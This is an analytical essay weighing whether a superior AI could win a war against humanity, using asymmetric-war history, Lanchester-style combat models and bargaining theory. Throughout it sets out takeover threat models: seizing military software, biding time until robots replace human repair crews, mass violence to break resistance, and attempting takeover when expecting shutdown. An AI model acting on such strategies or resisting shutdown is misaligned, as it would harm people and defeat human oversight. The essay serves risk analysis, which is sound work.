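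How long an AI would take to catch up with humanity depends more on growth rates than on the size of the initial gap. Suppose humanity has a million times the AI's resources and doubles them every 20 years. An AI that doubled its resources every year would catch up in about 21 years, and one that doubled them every month would catch up in about 20 months. Both results assume that nobody interferes and that the AI never runs short of anything it needs to grow, and Hoel could reasonably dispute either assumption.

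People might hand material power directly to AI through their armies. ScienceBlog reports that a crewed Chinese J-20 could cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. A country could then buy 4.7 times as many robotic fighters for the same money, and by the square law each crewed jet would need to be about 22 times as good as a robotic one to match them. If armies therefore buy many machines that run on software, an AI that gained control of the software would also gain the numbers that Hoel thinks it would lack.

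That transfer will not be automatic. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks that slow the American military's use of AI, even though the White House wants to "aggressively adopt" it. But people can give up control in practice while formally keeping it. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, describes the American air war against Iran that began in February 2026, in which the AI system Maven helped choose targets. At about 500 targets a day, the officers who approved the strikes had less than three minutes for each. One strike killed 150 people at an elementary school, reportedly because the system used data from before the school opened and nobody checked recent satellite images. Arquilla concludes that people who approve such strikes tend to defer to the machine.

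Maven has no known aims of its own, and Arquilla thinks the air campaign failed anyway. His account is evidence that officers under pressure will let software direct weapons they are supposed to control, but not that an AI would seize those weapons or use them well.

Outside the military, people might be less willing to give AI power. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in modern America who can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's power comes from his place in society, and Grace argues that an AI's power would also depend on what society allowed it to do. It might not be able to own property or vote, and the money from its work would normally go to its owners. She thinks people would have good reason to distrust it, although a very persuasive AI might talk some of them into giving it power.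 The work of an AI in that position would add to humanity's material strength but do little to increase its own.

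## Shared human vulnerabilities and the stronger side's dependence

If an AI did gain armies and factories, it would be a strong actor in the ordinary sense, and the record of lost wars would seem to apply to it. People who still expect it to win also reply that these wars pitted people against people. Guerrillas beat strong armies by killing, exhausting, frightening and fooling their soldiers. They hid among civilians, so soldiers could not tell who was a fighter, and they cut armies off from the local workers, informants and allies that occupiers usually need. An AI commanding machines might have few of these weaknesses, so the methods that worked in Vietnam could fail against it.

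The reply that an AI would lack the weaknesses of human armies is stronger for some weaknesses than for others. Fear and fatigue come from having a human body and mind, but any occupier, including an AI, would have trouble finding an enemy who hides.

### Soldiers who die, tire and take fright

An army that wants to keep its soldiers alive can't always use its best weapons. After heavy losses in open battle, North Vietnamese units learned to "cling to the belt" of the enemy, as Arreguín-Toft describes. They closed in so quickly that the Americans got no benefit from their aircraft and artillery, which might have hit their own side. An AI that could replace lost machines might fire even if it hit its own. It also wouldn't lose experience the way an army does when soldiers die, because a destroyed robot's software survives in other copies. But replacing machines would still use up metal, batteries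 and chips, so guerrillas could try to destroy them faster than the AI built them.

Soldiers and the voters who send them tire of a war. Most American soldiers served in Vietnam for about a year, so the army kept losing people who had just learned how to fight there. An AI would not need to send anyone home. Its machines would wear out, but repairs are easier to plan for than human exhaustion.

Fear can end a war with little fighting. In the summer of 2021, many Afghan soldiers surrendered or went home, and the Taliban entered Kabul almost unopposed. A commenter on *Drone Wars Endgame* (RussellThor, 2024), a forum post about armies of autonomous drones, points out that such armies have no morale problem and should therefore behave more as theoretical models predict. This seems right about the drones, but the AI directing them might still respond to threats if it wanted to keep existing, even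 if it felt nothing like fear.

Deception is harder to rule out. From 1968, American aircraft dropped sensors along North Vietnam's supply routes through Laos, and computers in Thailand used the signals to choose bombing targets. The North Vietnamese reportedly fooled the sensors with bags of urine and recordings of trucks. A superior AI would see through more of these tricks, but it would still depend on what its sensors picked up.

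Atkinson, Kress and MacKay add three handicaps to Lanchester's equations for battles: imperfect targeting, limits on where a force can deploy, and limited tolerance of losses. Replacing soldiers with machines mainly removes the last. The other two depend on terrain and on how well the enemy hides.

### Sanctuary and the forests of Chechnya

According to Arreguín-Toft, guerrilla strategy depends on sanctuary and a supportive population. Mao compared guerrillas to fish and the people to the sea they swim in.

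Foreign shelter helped the insurgents in Lyall and Wilson's study a great deal, while mountains did not. People fighting an AI at war with all of humanity would lose that advantage, because there would be no neutral country to shelter in. They would keep it if the AI held only part of the world and could not safely attack the rest.

The Murid War of 1830–59 shows that an army can overcome guerrillas without finding each fighter. Once the Russians cut down the Chechen forests, they could bring heavy artillery up to the mountain forts, which could withstand almost anything else.

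Felling the forests was only one cause of Russia's victory. Arreguín-Toft lists this war among eight in which conciliation, which includes bribes, amnesties and political reforms, affected the outcome. The end of the Crimean War in 1856 had also freed Russian troops for the Caucasus. Destroying cover did not always work. The United States sprayed millions of gallons of herbicide over South Vietnam, but its enemies still had tunnels, villages and bases across the border.

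An AI might not need to cut down a forest if it had enough drones with heat sensors to watch what moved beneath the trees. Caves and crowded cities would be harder to search. People who hid there might survive for a long time, but that alone would not stop the AI from controlling everything else.

### Deitchman's model of hidden fighters

In *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962), the American defense analyst Seymour Deitchman worked out how much hiding is worth in a fight. His guerrillas can see the soldiers and aim at them. The soldiers can't see the guerrillas, so they fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are. With *G* guerrillas and *C* soldiers:

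- *C* shrinks at the rate *b* × *G*
- *G* shrinks at the rate *a* × *C* × *G*

Here *b* is the effectiveness of each guerrilla's aimed fire, and *a* is the rate at which one soldier's unaimed fire hits any particular guerrilla. The second rate includes *G* because a blind shot is more likely to hit someone when more people are hiding in the area. Dividing one rate by the other shows that *bG* − (*a*/2)*C*² stays constant during the fight. The guerrillas therefore win if

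*b* · *G* > (*a*/2) · *C*²

Squaring the soldiers' numbers helps them, but *a* can be extremely small. The strength of unaimed fire is inversely proportional to the area over which the enemy has spread out (MacKay 2005, *Lanchester combat models*), so guerrillas who disperse over twice the area cut *a* in half.

Suppose 100 guerrillas fight 1,000 soldiers. Each guerrilla hits one soldier per 100 hours of fighting, so *b* is 0.01. Each soldier hits any particular guerrilla once per million hours, so *a* is 0.000001. With 1,000 soldiers firing at 100 guerrillas, the soldiers at first hit one guerrilla every ten hours. The guerrillas' side of the inequality is 1 and the soldiers' side is 0.5, so the guerrillas win despite being outnumbered ten to one.

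Better detection changes the result quickly. In the table, a soldier who can see a guerrilla shoots as effectively as the guerrillas do.

| What the soldiers can do | Winner | Survivors on the winning side |
|---|---|---|
| Fire blindly into the whole area | Guerrillas | 50 of 100 |
| Narrow the search to a third of the area, which triples *a* | Soldiers | About 577 of 1,000 |
| Aim one shot in a hundred at a guerrilla they have spotted and fire the rest blindly | Soldiers | About 620 of 1,000 |
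| See every guerrilla | Soldiers | About 995 of 1,000 |

The last row follows Lanchester's square law because both sides can aim. The soldiers have the same numbers and weapons in every row, yet they lose all 1,000 men in the first and only about five in the last. If an AI's advantage were mostly in noticing things, it would matter most here. The AI would not need to notice everything, since having a real target in sight for 1% of its shots would be enough to reverse the result.

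The numbers are invented, and real guerrillas would not stand and fight once they realized the enemy could see them. They could scatter, go underground and give up their phones, although attacking would then be harder. Deitchman also found that defenders who beat guerrillas had needed far more troops than their enemies, and he thought that ratio would be extremely difficult to reduce. His conclusion was about the armies of his time, but armies with better sensors have since lost anyway, as in Afghanistan.

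### Civilians in the line of fire

An army that fires blindly also hits civilians, and some of their relatives and neighbors may then join the guerrillas. Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki (2025), in *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare*, add this recruitment to Lanchester's combat equations and find that a side can sometimes lose by using more firepower.

The result depends on how insurgent recruitment responds to harm to civilians. On one curve in the paper, a little harm has almost no effect, but more harm raises recruitment sharply until it levels off. On another, recruitment rises and then falls, because the community has no one left to recruit or turns against the fighters. The paper cites Guatemala and El Salvador, where brutal campaigns cut insurgents off from the population. It also cautions that a link between civilian deaths and recruitment can't be assumed without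 evidence.

If the second curve is right, an occupier is worst off in the middle, where it does enough harm to make enemies but not enough to crush them. An AI could avoid that position, and so defeat the guerrillas, in two ways. It could identify fighters accurately, which would give civilians less reason to join them, or, if it were indifferent to human life, it could kill so many people that recruitment collapsed.

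Guerrillas therefore take a large risk when they count on the enemy's restraint. After the British captured Bloemfontein, a Boer capital in South Africa, in March 1900, the Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. According to Arreguín-Toft, their faith in British civility tipped the decision toward a guerrilla war. The British later put Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. The British did not intend these deaths, which outnumbered the combat casualties of both sides combined.

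### Informants, workers and allies

Occupiers have rarely had enough of their own people to run a country. Around 1900, about a thousand senior British officials governed nearly 300 million people in India. Indians collected the taxes, staffed the courts and filled most of the army's ranks. When a large part of the Indian army rebelled in 1857, Britain recaptured Delhi with the help of Sikh, Punjabi and Gurkha soldiers. The political scientist Paul MacDonald's 2014 book *Networks of Domination* argues that imperial conquests depended on the invader's ties to local elites, who could provide allies and information.

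Britain depended on Indians and still ruled much of India for well over a century, which gives skeptics less reason to hope that people would refuse to collaborate with an AI. Dependence limits a ruler only if enough people withdraw their help at the same time, and each may have reasons not to, such as wages, fear or an old quarrel with the neighbors. An AI could also employ people who didn't know whom they were working for.

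Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress (2011), in *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts*, model a war in which both sides rely on the population for fighters, information and most supplies. Each side gains areas by fighting for them, and it fights better where the local people support it. If nobody changes loyalties, the sizes of the two forces at the start make no difference to who wins. A side supported by a share *S* of the population wins outright only if

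*r* < *S* / (1 − *S*)

where *r* is the rate at which its opponents free areas that support them, divided by the rate at which it seizes those areas. An AI with 1% of people on its side would have to be more than 99 times as effective at seizing hostile areas as the people there were at freeing them. This is encouraging for the skeptic, but it assumes that the AI needs people for most of its resources.

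The result changes if people switch to whichever side seems to be winning. Stalemates then become unstable, and one side ends up with the whole population. An AI with few supporters at first could gain many by winning early.

The authors had no reliable data to test the model with, and its forecasts have a mixed record. In June 2011 they thought a long stalemate was most likely in Libya, but the rebels took the capital that August. They also suggested that the Afghan government could prevent a Taliban takeover by keeping the support of the people it already controlled. That forecast assumed that loyalties were fixed, but the collapse of 2021 looks more like the version of the model in which people join the likely winner. The model does imply that a side can't lose while it has foreign air support that the enemy can't shoot down, and the Afghan government fell as it was losing that support.

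### Power, chips and repair

The skeptic's strongest point is that an AI needs people in a way that no colonial army did. It runs on machines that people build, power and repair. If outside power fails, a data center can run only as long as its batteries and generators last. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, using parts from thousands of suppliers, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. If the people in this chain stopped work, an AI could run on its existing chips for years but would have great trouble making more.

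The equipment is also hard to hide. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a power station near San Jose, California, and were never caught. Repairs took almost a month, although the utility kept customers supplied by rerouting power. A few people with rifles could do a lot of damage, but a grid with repair crews can recover from it. An AI fighting humanity would need crews that kept working for it. People also need electricity for things such as hospitals and water pumps, so cutting the AI's supply would hurt them too.

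Advances in robots will partly determine how long this dependence lasts. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, but most repeat a fixed task and need people to install and maintain them. Amazon deployed its millionth robot in 2025 while still employing about 1.5 million people. By the robotics company Figure's own account, published later that year, its humanlike robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina over about 1,250 hours, and the forearm was the part that failed most often. In January 2026, Hyundai announced plans to have humanlike robots sorting parts at its Georgia factory by 2028 and assembling components by 2030.

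Today's robots are a long way from running a chip factory or replacing a damaged power transformer without human help. For now, an AI that wiped out its human workforce would probably destroy itself. But this dependence gives the AI a reason to wait, much as a guerrilla force avoids battle until it is stronger. It is therefore good evidence against a violent takeover soon, but much weaker evidence against one after robots can do the repairs.

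### Whether autonomous weapons favor the weak

Weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves might help people resist an AI or help the AI control people. The military scholars T. X. Hammes, Paul Scharre and Sarah Kreps have argued that such weapons will tend to favor weaker or poorer forces. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* examines their reasons and finds them plausible but incomplete. Cheap drones could overwhelm a few expensive weapons. Insurgents may accept more mistakes than a government would, and a government has more buildings, officials and large vehicles for them to attack.

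In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 cheap drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack bombers at bases as far away as Siberia. The data centers and power lines that an AI had to protect would be similar targets. But Ukraine is a state with its own drone industry, and a hidden resistance might struggle to get good parts in large numbers.

The same article explains how drones could help the stronger side more. Drones that are too unreliable to trust with killing can still watch roads and look for smuggled weapons, since a mistake in surveillance does less harm. This helps regular forces more than insurgents, because mountain caves are harder to find without drones than government buildings are. The best defenses against drone swarms might also be large laser systems that insurgents could neither afford nor hide. In the late nineteenth century, some naval thinkers expected cheap torpedo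 boats to make big warships obsolete, but navies countered them with nets, faster guns and destroyers.

Georgetown Security Studies Review is about human governments and insurgents, and it makes no forecast. If the stronger side were an AI that was very good at hacking, autonomous drones would be risky for the people fighting it. They might be safer with rifles and homemade mines, which have no software to attack.

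### Flaws that every copy shares

An AI could also have weaknesses that armies lack. The program KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human professional, but in 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat it in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. He slowly surrounded a group of its stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board, a trick most human players would have noticed. Researchers had discovered the flaw by training another program to find KataGo's mistakes. KataGo's developers then trained it to resist the attack, but researchers found new ways to beat it.

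A trick that fools one copy of an AI should fool every other copy, whereas a trick that fools one soldier may not fool the next. If thousands of copies of one AI ran an army, a single flaw could disable all of them at once. The AI could protect itself by making its copies different, but then some of them might not stay loyal.

The researchers could find KataGo's flaw because they had a copy of the program and could test it as often as they liked. Few armies have been able to rehearse against an exact copy of the enemy's commander. The developers of a hostile AI might be able to do so if they still had a copy that the AI had not altered. They would have to find a flaw and use it before the AI found and fixed it.

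## Limited war aims and what counted as winning

In the best-known wars that strong powers lost, the weaker side did not destroy the stronger army. The United States left Vietnam and Afghanistan, France left Indochina and Algeria, and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan, though each could have kept fighting. Their opponents could not march on Washington, Paris or Moscow, so the losers could withdraw without risking invasion at home.

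This is the basis for the third reply to skeptics from people who expect a superior AI to win. They argue that an AI at war with humanity might have nowhere to retreat to and everything to lose, so wars that strong powers chose to quit would be poor evidence about such an AI.

### How a power gap leads to withdrawal

The idea that strong actors lose because they care less has a standard version in political science. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, explained these defeats in four steps:

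1. The strong side can invade the weak side, which cannot invade it in return.
2. The weak side therefore fights for survival, while the strong side fights for something it can afford to lose. This is interest asymmetry.
3. Because the strong side's survival is not at stake, the war has to compete with everything else its people want. Casualties, taxes and conscription turn more and more of them against it, which Mack calls political vulnerability.
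4. If the weak side avoids defeat for long enough, opponents of the war force the strong side's leaders to withdraw.

Battles matter in this theory mainly for their effect on politics at home. The French garrison that surrendered at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 was only about 3% of France's forces in Indochina, but its loss destroyed the government's ability to continue the war. France later won the Battle of Algiers and still granted all the Algerian rebels' original demands.

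Mack also thought low stakes change what people will tolerate. The British public accepted the firebombing of German cities when its survival was in danger, but many Americans protested against napalm and herbicides in Vietnam. He argued that dictatorships have this problem too, because members of their elites also compete for resources. Portugal's rulers, for example, were divided over their African wars before the 1974 coup.

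Arreguín-Toft raises three objections to Mack's theory:

- **Power is a poor guide to interest.** Britain fought the Boer republics partly because it believed that its empire depended on India, that India depended on the sea route around the Cape, and that the Cape depended on controlling the land to its north. A great power can convince itself that a small war is vital, and its resolve may grow once it is fighting.
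- **The theory doesn't explain why some wars last.** Public patience takes time to run out. Mack suggests that guerrilla warfare supplies the delay, but not all weak actors use it, and some that do lose quickly.
- **The theory doesn't explain the trend.** Weak actors have become more successful even at the same ratio of power.

These objections weaken Mack's theory more than they weaken the reply about AI. The reply requires only that the strong actors could survive losing, not that power causes indifference. Britain could have survived without the Boer republics, whatever its ministers believed.

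Algeria is a harder case for the reply. France treated it as part of its own territory, about a million European settlers lived there, and the army eventually sent 400,000 men. François Mitterrand, then interior minister, declared at the start that the only negotiation was war. A strong actor can care a great deal and still leave when staying does it too much harm. But mainland France was never in danger, and the settlers, who stood to lose their homes, fought hardest against independence.

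### Aims and deaths in Vietnam

On 3 February 1966, Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, said that the United States did not intend to destroy or overthrow North Vietnam's government. It wanted the North to stop supporting the insurgency in the South, so success depended on a decision that only the North's leaders could make.

American officials assumed that North Vietnam would give up after some number of casualties. They argued bitterly about what that number was and whether reaching it would achieve anything. According to Arreguín-Toft, McNamara concluded in 1967 that reaching it would amount to virtual genocide.

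The losses on the two sides show how far apart their limits were. In 1995 Vietnam's government put the number of communist fighters killed between 1954 and 1975 at 1.1 million, about 19 for each of the 58,000 Americans. The two halves of Vietnam had roughly 35 million people in 1965, so the communist side lost about 3% of the country's population, compared with 0.03% for the United States. An equal share of Americans would have been about six million people. (South Vietnam's army, which fought on the American side, lost perhaps 250,000 soldiers.)

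The side that lost far more people won the Vietnam War. The Tet offensive of 1968, a wave of attacks on South Vietnam's cities, was a military disaster for the communists. Mack still calls it a major strategic defeat for the United States, because President Lyndon Johnson decided not to run again and the government refused the army's request for another 200,000 men. At most, about a quarter of one percent of Americans were serving in Vietnam at any one time.

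This supports the limited-aims reply, since the United States had far more force available than it chose to use. But Arreguín-Toft argues that American leaders cared a great deal about South Vietnam and limited the war because they feared that China would enter it and start a third world war. Chinese troops had entered the Korean War in 1950, when American forces approached China's border.

If he is right, American indifference and the presence of another great power both protected North Vietnam. An AI might also have to hold back if it had powerful rivals, whether nuclear states or other AIs, but without them it would be freer to escalate than the United States was.

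More force would not necessarily have achieved the American aim either. Destroying the North would have removed the army that took Saigon in 1975, but it would not have given South Vietnam a government that its people wanted to defend.

### Aims that force can achieve alone

*War Aims and War Outcomes* (Sullivan 2007) examines why major powers often fail to achieve even modest aims against much weaker opponents. Sullivan separates aims that a strong state can achieve by force alone, such as capturing territory, from aims that require the target to comply, such as getting a government to change its policy. Military strength matters more for the first kind, and the target's willingness to suffer matters more for the second. Because a state can't measure that willingness before a war the way it can count tanks, it is more likely to underestimate how hard it will be to win when it needs compliance.

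According to the University of Georgia's *Power play*, an article about the study, the most powerful states failed to achieve their objectives in 39% of their military operations since the Second World War. Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*, a profile of her research, gives separate results for the two kinds of aim from a later article:

| What the major power wanted | Average length | Achieved its main aim |
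|---|---|---|
| Something force alone could achieve | 15 months | 75% |
| Something that needed the target's compliance | 36 months | Less than 50% |

Failure was therefore at least twice as common when the strong side needed compliance. Iraq is an example of both results. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait after about six weeks of fighting, and in 2003 American forces took Baghdad in three weeks. They then spent years trying to get Iraqis to accept a new political order and never fully ended the violence.

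The percentages depend on how a researcher describes each war's main aim. The 2003 Iraq war, for example, looks like a quick success under one aim and a long failure under another. Wars whose aims require compliance may also be harder for other reasons, such as being fought among civilians more often. Still, the difference is large and has a plausible cause.

Mack's theory suggests that a strong side with more at stake would stay longer and accept more losses. But Sullivan's distinction implies that if the strong side wants cooperation, staying longer may not produce it, because the people on the other side still have to decide to cooperate. The strong side can threaten, pay or replace them, but it avoids the problem entirely only if its aim doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation.

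### Fighting without restraint

If guerrillas survive because their stronger enemy shows restraint, a strong actor willing to attack the population should defeat them. Arreguín-Toft predicts this, and the South African War of 1899–1902 matches the prediction.

*The Boer War* describes how the British commander, Lord Kitchener, set out to cut off the Boers' mounted units, called commandos, from their supplies after the Boers turned to guerrilla war. British troops burned about 30,000 farms and moved the families into concentration camps. Boer women and children died there, and at least 14,000 black South Africans died in separate camps. The British also divided the countryside with lines of fortified posts joined by barbed wire, and the last commandos surrendered in May 1902. Downes uses this war in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* to challenge the common belief that violence against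 civilians defeats guerrillas only if it is selective.

But Britain did not get everything it wanted. In the 1902 peace treaty, it promised the Boers eventual self-government and £3 million for rebuilding. By 1910 Louis Botha, who had commanded Boer forces, was prime minister of a united South Africa within the British Empire. Securing Europe, a research project on nineteenth-century security, connects the memory of British methods to the National Party's election victory in 1948, which led to apartheid and to South Africa's departure from the Commonwealth in 1961. Much else happened between the treaty and that election, so the war was at most one cause of the result.

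Germany went further in South West Africa, now Namibia. The Herero rebelled in January 1904, and General Lothar von Trotha defeated them at the Waterberg in August and drove them into the desert. In October he ordered his troops to shoot any Herero man found within the colony, armed or not, and to drive women and children back into the desert. His soldiers guarded the waterholes. The government in Berlin cancelled the order in December, but many survivors then died in labor camps. Of about 80,000 Herero, perhaps 15,000 were still in the colony in 1911. The Nama began a guerrilla war in late 1904 that lasted about three years, and roughly half of them died.

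Germany kept the colony until South African troops took it in 1915. The Herero and Nama could not outlast an enemy that was willing to hold the colony without them. The case doesn't fit Arreguín-Toft's theory. His appendix lists it as a war between opposite approaches, presumably because the Herero fought openly at the Waterberg, and he expects the weak actor to win such wars. The theory treats violence against civilians mainly as a way to break an enemy's will, but an army that kills most of a population can win without breaking its will.

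The Soviet war in Afghanistan shows that brutality can also fail. Soviet troops invaded in December 1979 to support a communist government. They bombed villages, wrecked irrigation systems and scattered mines, and about a million Afghans died. More than five million fled, mostly to Pakistan and Iran. Yet the last Soviet troops left in February 1989, after about 15,000 Soviet deaths, and the government they had supported fell in 1992.

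The guerrillas still found support even after the Soviet Union drove people out of the Afghan countryside. Refugees in Pakistan were largely beyond Soviet reach, and the resistance recruited among them while the United States, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan supplied it with weapons. Although the Soviet Union treated Afghans savagely, its own commitment was limited. It kept only about 100,000 troops in a country bigger than France and never invaded Pakistan.

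Pakistan's 1971 campaign in East Pakistan also failed. Military Strategy Magazine includes it among genocides that began with a government's attempt to crush an insurgency. Pakistan's army killed at least several hundred thousand people, and about ten million fled to India. India invaded in December, the Pakistani forces surrendered within two weeks, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh.

| War | Outside help for the weaker side | Result |
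|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1899–1902 | Very little | Britain won and later granted self-government |
| South West Africa, 1904–08 | Very little | Germany kept the colony until 1915 |
| East Pakistan, 1971 | India invaded | Pakistan lost the territory |
| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | Weapons, money and shelter in Pakistan | The Soviet Union withdrew |

In these four wars, violence against civilians succeeded when the victims were isolated and failed when a powerful neighboring country supported them. Four chosen cases can't prove a rule, but the pattern fits Lyall and Wilson's finding that foreign aid and shelter helped insurgents.

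### Statistical evidence on violence against civilians

Larger studies of whether such violence works disagree. In a separate study, Lyall compared Chechen villages Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages it did not shell. Insurgent attacks fell by about 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. But Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas found that American bombing of South Vietnamese villages shifted control toward the Viet Cong.

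The two studies measured different things in different wars, and both looked mostly at local effects over short periods. Quiet in a village doesn't show that its people accept the government, since they may be frightened, the village's fighters may have moved elsewhere, or few people may be left.

Comparing whole wars can give a misleading picture of whether attacking civilians helps a government win. *Victims of War*, the Wilson Quarterly's review of Downes's book on the subject, reports his view that desperation drives even democracies to attack civilians. If governments do this mostly in wars that are going badly, it will be associated with defeat even if it improves their chances. It could also be associated with victory without contributing to it, since a government may be more willing to use violence against a group too isolated to get help.

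Much of the older research also leaves out colonial wars, which matter most here. MacDonald points out in *Civilized Barbarism* that most studies of violence against civilians cover only wars between states or civil wars. He assembled data on 193 colonial wars from 1816 to 2003, but he used them to study why colonial powers harmed civilians, not whether doing so helped them win.

Britain's later wars support the same conclusion as its war in South Africa, but weakly. According to Scarinzi, British forces used violence indiscriminately in Kenya in the 1950s but tried to avoid harming civilians in Cyprus. Arreguín-Toft counts Kenya as a British victory and Cyprus as a defeat. Yet Kenya became independent in 1963 under Jomo Kenyatta, whom the British had imprisoned as a leader of the rebellion.

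Unrestrained violence can destroy a resistance, especially an isolated one, but it is less useful for getting people to accept a ruler, which is what most of the strong actors wanted. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that a strong actor wins whenever it stops holding back.

### What an AI would have at stake

A government that used AI to fight its wars would still have voters or a ruling elite, so Mack's theory would still apply. Machines could weaken the effect by reducing the government's own casualties. During NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, enemy fire killed no NATO personnel, and the alliance outlasted its opponent. A state that sent robots instead of soldiers might be able to fight a distant war for much longer, though it would still have to pay for the robots.

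An AI acting for itself could be in a very different position from a strong power fighting a limited war. If losing meant people would shut it down or change its goals, the war would be total for both sides. The AI would have no public to satisfy, and copies of it with the same goals might not split into factions.

Mack described a human version of this when he wrote that European settlers in Africa would be more formidable than the empires behind them, because their survival was at stake and almost nothing would restrain their use of force. White settlers in Rhodesia declared independence from Britain in 1965 and fought a long war to avoid majority rule, but they lost, and the country became Zimbabwe in 1980. They were not strong actors in the usual sense, however, because they were outnumbered by more than 20 to 1 and depended on South Africa, which eventually pressed them to compromise.

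Governments fighting rebels at home are a broader test, because a state can't withdraw from its own territory. In RAND's tally of insurgencies, governments won only slightly more often than insurgents, so being unable to withdraw doesn't guarantee victory. One reason is that the people in a government can often flee. Batista fled Cuba, and President Ashraf Ghani flew out of Afghanistan in 2021. An AI might have no such exit, so it might be more committed to fighting on than these governments were.

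The reply is weaker about what the AI would want. Having everything to lose in a war doesn't mean wanting everything. An AI might want only to keep running, to have more computing power, or to stop people from building a rival. Sullivan's distinction suggests that some of these aims would be much harder to achieve than others:

- **Seizing a group of data centers** needs mainly force, at least at first.
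- **Stopping people from ever building a rival AI** needs lasting compliance from every country that could do it, or constant surveillance and the power to punish.
- **Keeping people at work in power stations and factories** needs cooperation from millions of them every day.
- **Taking all the land and energy on Earth** needs no cooperation once machines can do the work, and people would simply be in the way.

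The lost wars are most encouraging for the second and third aims. For the last aim, the war in South West Africa is a closer comparison than the Vietnam War.

An AI might not spare people even if their work were useful to it. Theodor Leutwein, the governor of South West Africa, argued against exterminating the Herero because the colony needed them as laborers and cattle breeders. He had no moral objection to colonial rule, and he was right about the economy, but most of the Herero died anyway. Being useful protects people only if whoever is in charge acts on that interest in time, and only as long as their work is worth more than the resources it takes. Even then, they can be kept alive and still dominated, as the Herero in the colony's labor camps were.

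An AI might also prefer a bargain to a war, since even the winner of a war loses something by fighting. Suppose the two sides disagree over something worth 100, the AI has an 80% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 70 to the AI (80 minus 10) and 10 to humanity (20 minus 10). Any deal that gives the AI between 70 and 90, and humanity the rest, leaves both better off than fighting. The AI would get most of what it wanted without a war, even if a skeptic could call this a failure to dominate.

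The deal may also not last. If the AI's chance of winning later rises to 95%, war becomes worth 85 to it, and it has a reason to reopen any agreement worth less. People who foresaw this might decide to fight while they still had a 20% chance of winning. The peace agreement of January 1973 had a similar weakness. Both Vietnamese sides soon broke the ceasefire, and once American troops had gone, no one with enough power was willing to hold the North to its promises.

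## How much the wars should change an estimate

Taken at face value, the wars that skeptics cite are a reason for alarm. The stronger side won 71.5% of the wars on Arreguín-Toft's list, so a forecast about AI based only on that list would start from that figure. The weaker side's prospects are worse if it has to win more than once. If humanity faced three independent attempts to take control, each with a 28.5% chance of failing, its chance of surviving all three would be 0.285³, or about 2.3%.

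Neither number applies directly to AI. The 71.5% describes sides with more people and soldiers, which a newly built AI would not have, and it averages two centuries in which the odds changed greatly. Weak actors won 51.2% of the wars in 1950–99, and at that rate the chance of surviving three contests is about 13%. "Surviving" also means something different in these wars, because most of the peoples who lost still existed afterwards, and some, like the Boers, were soon back in power.

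The 2.3% also depends on the three contests being independent, which they probably wouldn't be. Suppose there is a 28.5% chance that humans have some lasting advantage, such as control of the power stations, and that this advantage always decides the result. Their chance of surviving all three attempts is then still 28.5%, because the same advantage would save them each time. A failed attempt could also change the odds of the next one, since people might shut down similar systems and an AI that was still running might learn from its mistakes.

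### When a chance of failure deters an attack

An attacker that will probably win may still decide not to try. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this in the case of a nuclear first strike. If π is the probability that the strike succeeds, *D* is the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and *I* is a cost it pays either way, the attacker breaks even when the prize is worth

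*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Without *I*, an attacker with a 71.5% chance of success needs a prize worth at least 0.4 times the damage from failure. At 50%, the prize must be worth as much as the damage, and at 10%, nine times as much. A 28.5% chance of failure can therefore deter an attacker if failure would be disastrous and the prize is modest.

But the formula assumes that waiting is safe, as it more or less was in the Cold War. The paper argues that a race to AGI is different, because the state that finishes second will be dominated even if it never attacks anyone. An AI could face a similar choice. If it expected people to shut it down anyway, it would have little to lose by attempting a takeover, and even a large chance of failure might not deter it. It would have much more to lose if it expected them to leave it running.

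### Three hypotheses about superiority

The lost wars should change an estimate only if some views of superiority predicted them better than others did. Three simple views are:

- **Any clear superiority wins.** A side that is plainly stronger or more capable reliably gets control.
- **Only very large capability gaps are decisive.** A modest lead often fails, but an enormous one reliably succeeds.
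- **No gap is decisive.** Even an enormous lead does not reliably bring control.

Suppose someone considers these views equally probable before looking at the wars. They then estimate each view's likelihood, which is how probable the record of lost wars would be if that view were true. Under Bayes' rule, a view's updated probability is its starting probability multiplied by its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products for all the views. The likelihoods here are only illustrative.

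| Hypothesis | Before | Likelihood | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any clear superiority wins | 33.3% | 0.02 | 1.6% |
| Only very large gaps are decisive | 33.3% | 0.6 | 49.2% |
| No gap is decisive | 33.3% | 0.6 | 49.2% |

The wars nearly eliminate the first hypothesis. If superior sides won 98% of the time, they would have lost about four of the 200 wars on the list, but they lost 57. The likelihood of 0.02 allows for a small chance that the list is badly misleading. The other two hypotheses remain equally likely because both allow for defeats like the one in Vietnam.

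The wars lower the probability of an AI victory more for a modestly superior AI than for a vastly superior one. A modestly superior AI reliably wins only under the first hypothesis, so the probability that it would do so falls from 33% to 1.6%. A vastly superior AI wins under either of the first two hypotheses, so the probability that it would win falls from 67% to 51%.

Even that second drop comes entirely from giving up the first hypothesis, which many people who worry about superintelligence never held. Someone who initially gave it only 2% and split the rest equally between the other two would move from 51% to 50%. They have probably already heard of Vietnam, and if their starting estimate took it into account, updating on it again would count the same evidence twice.

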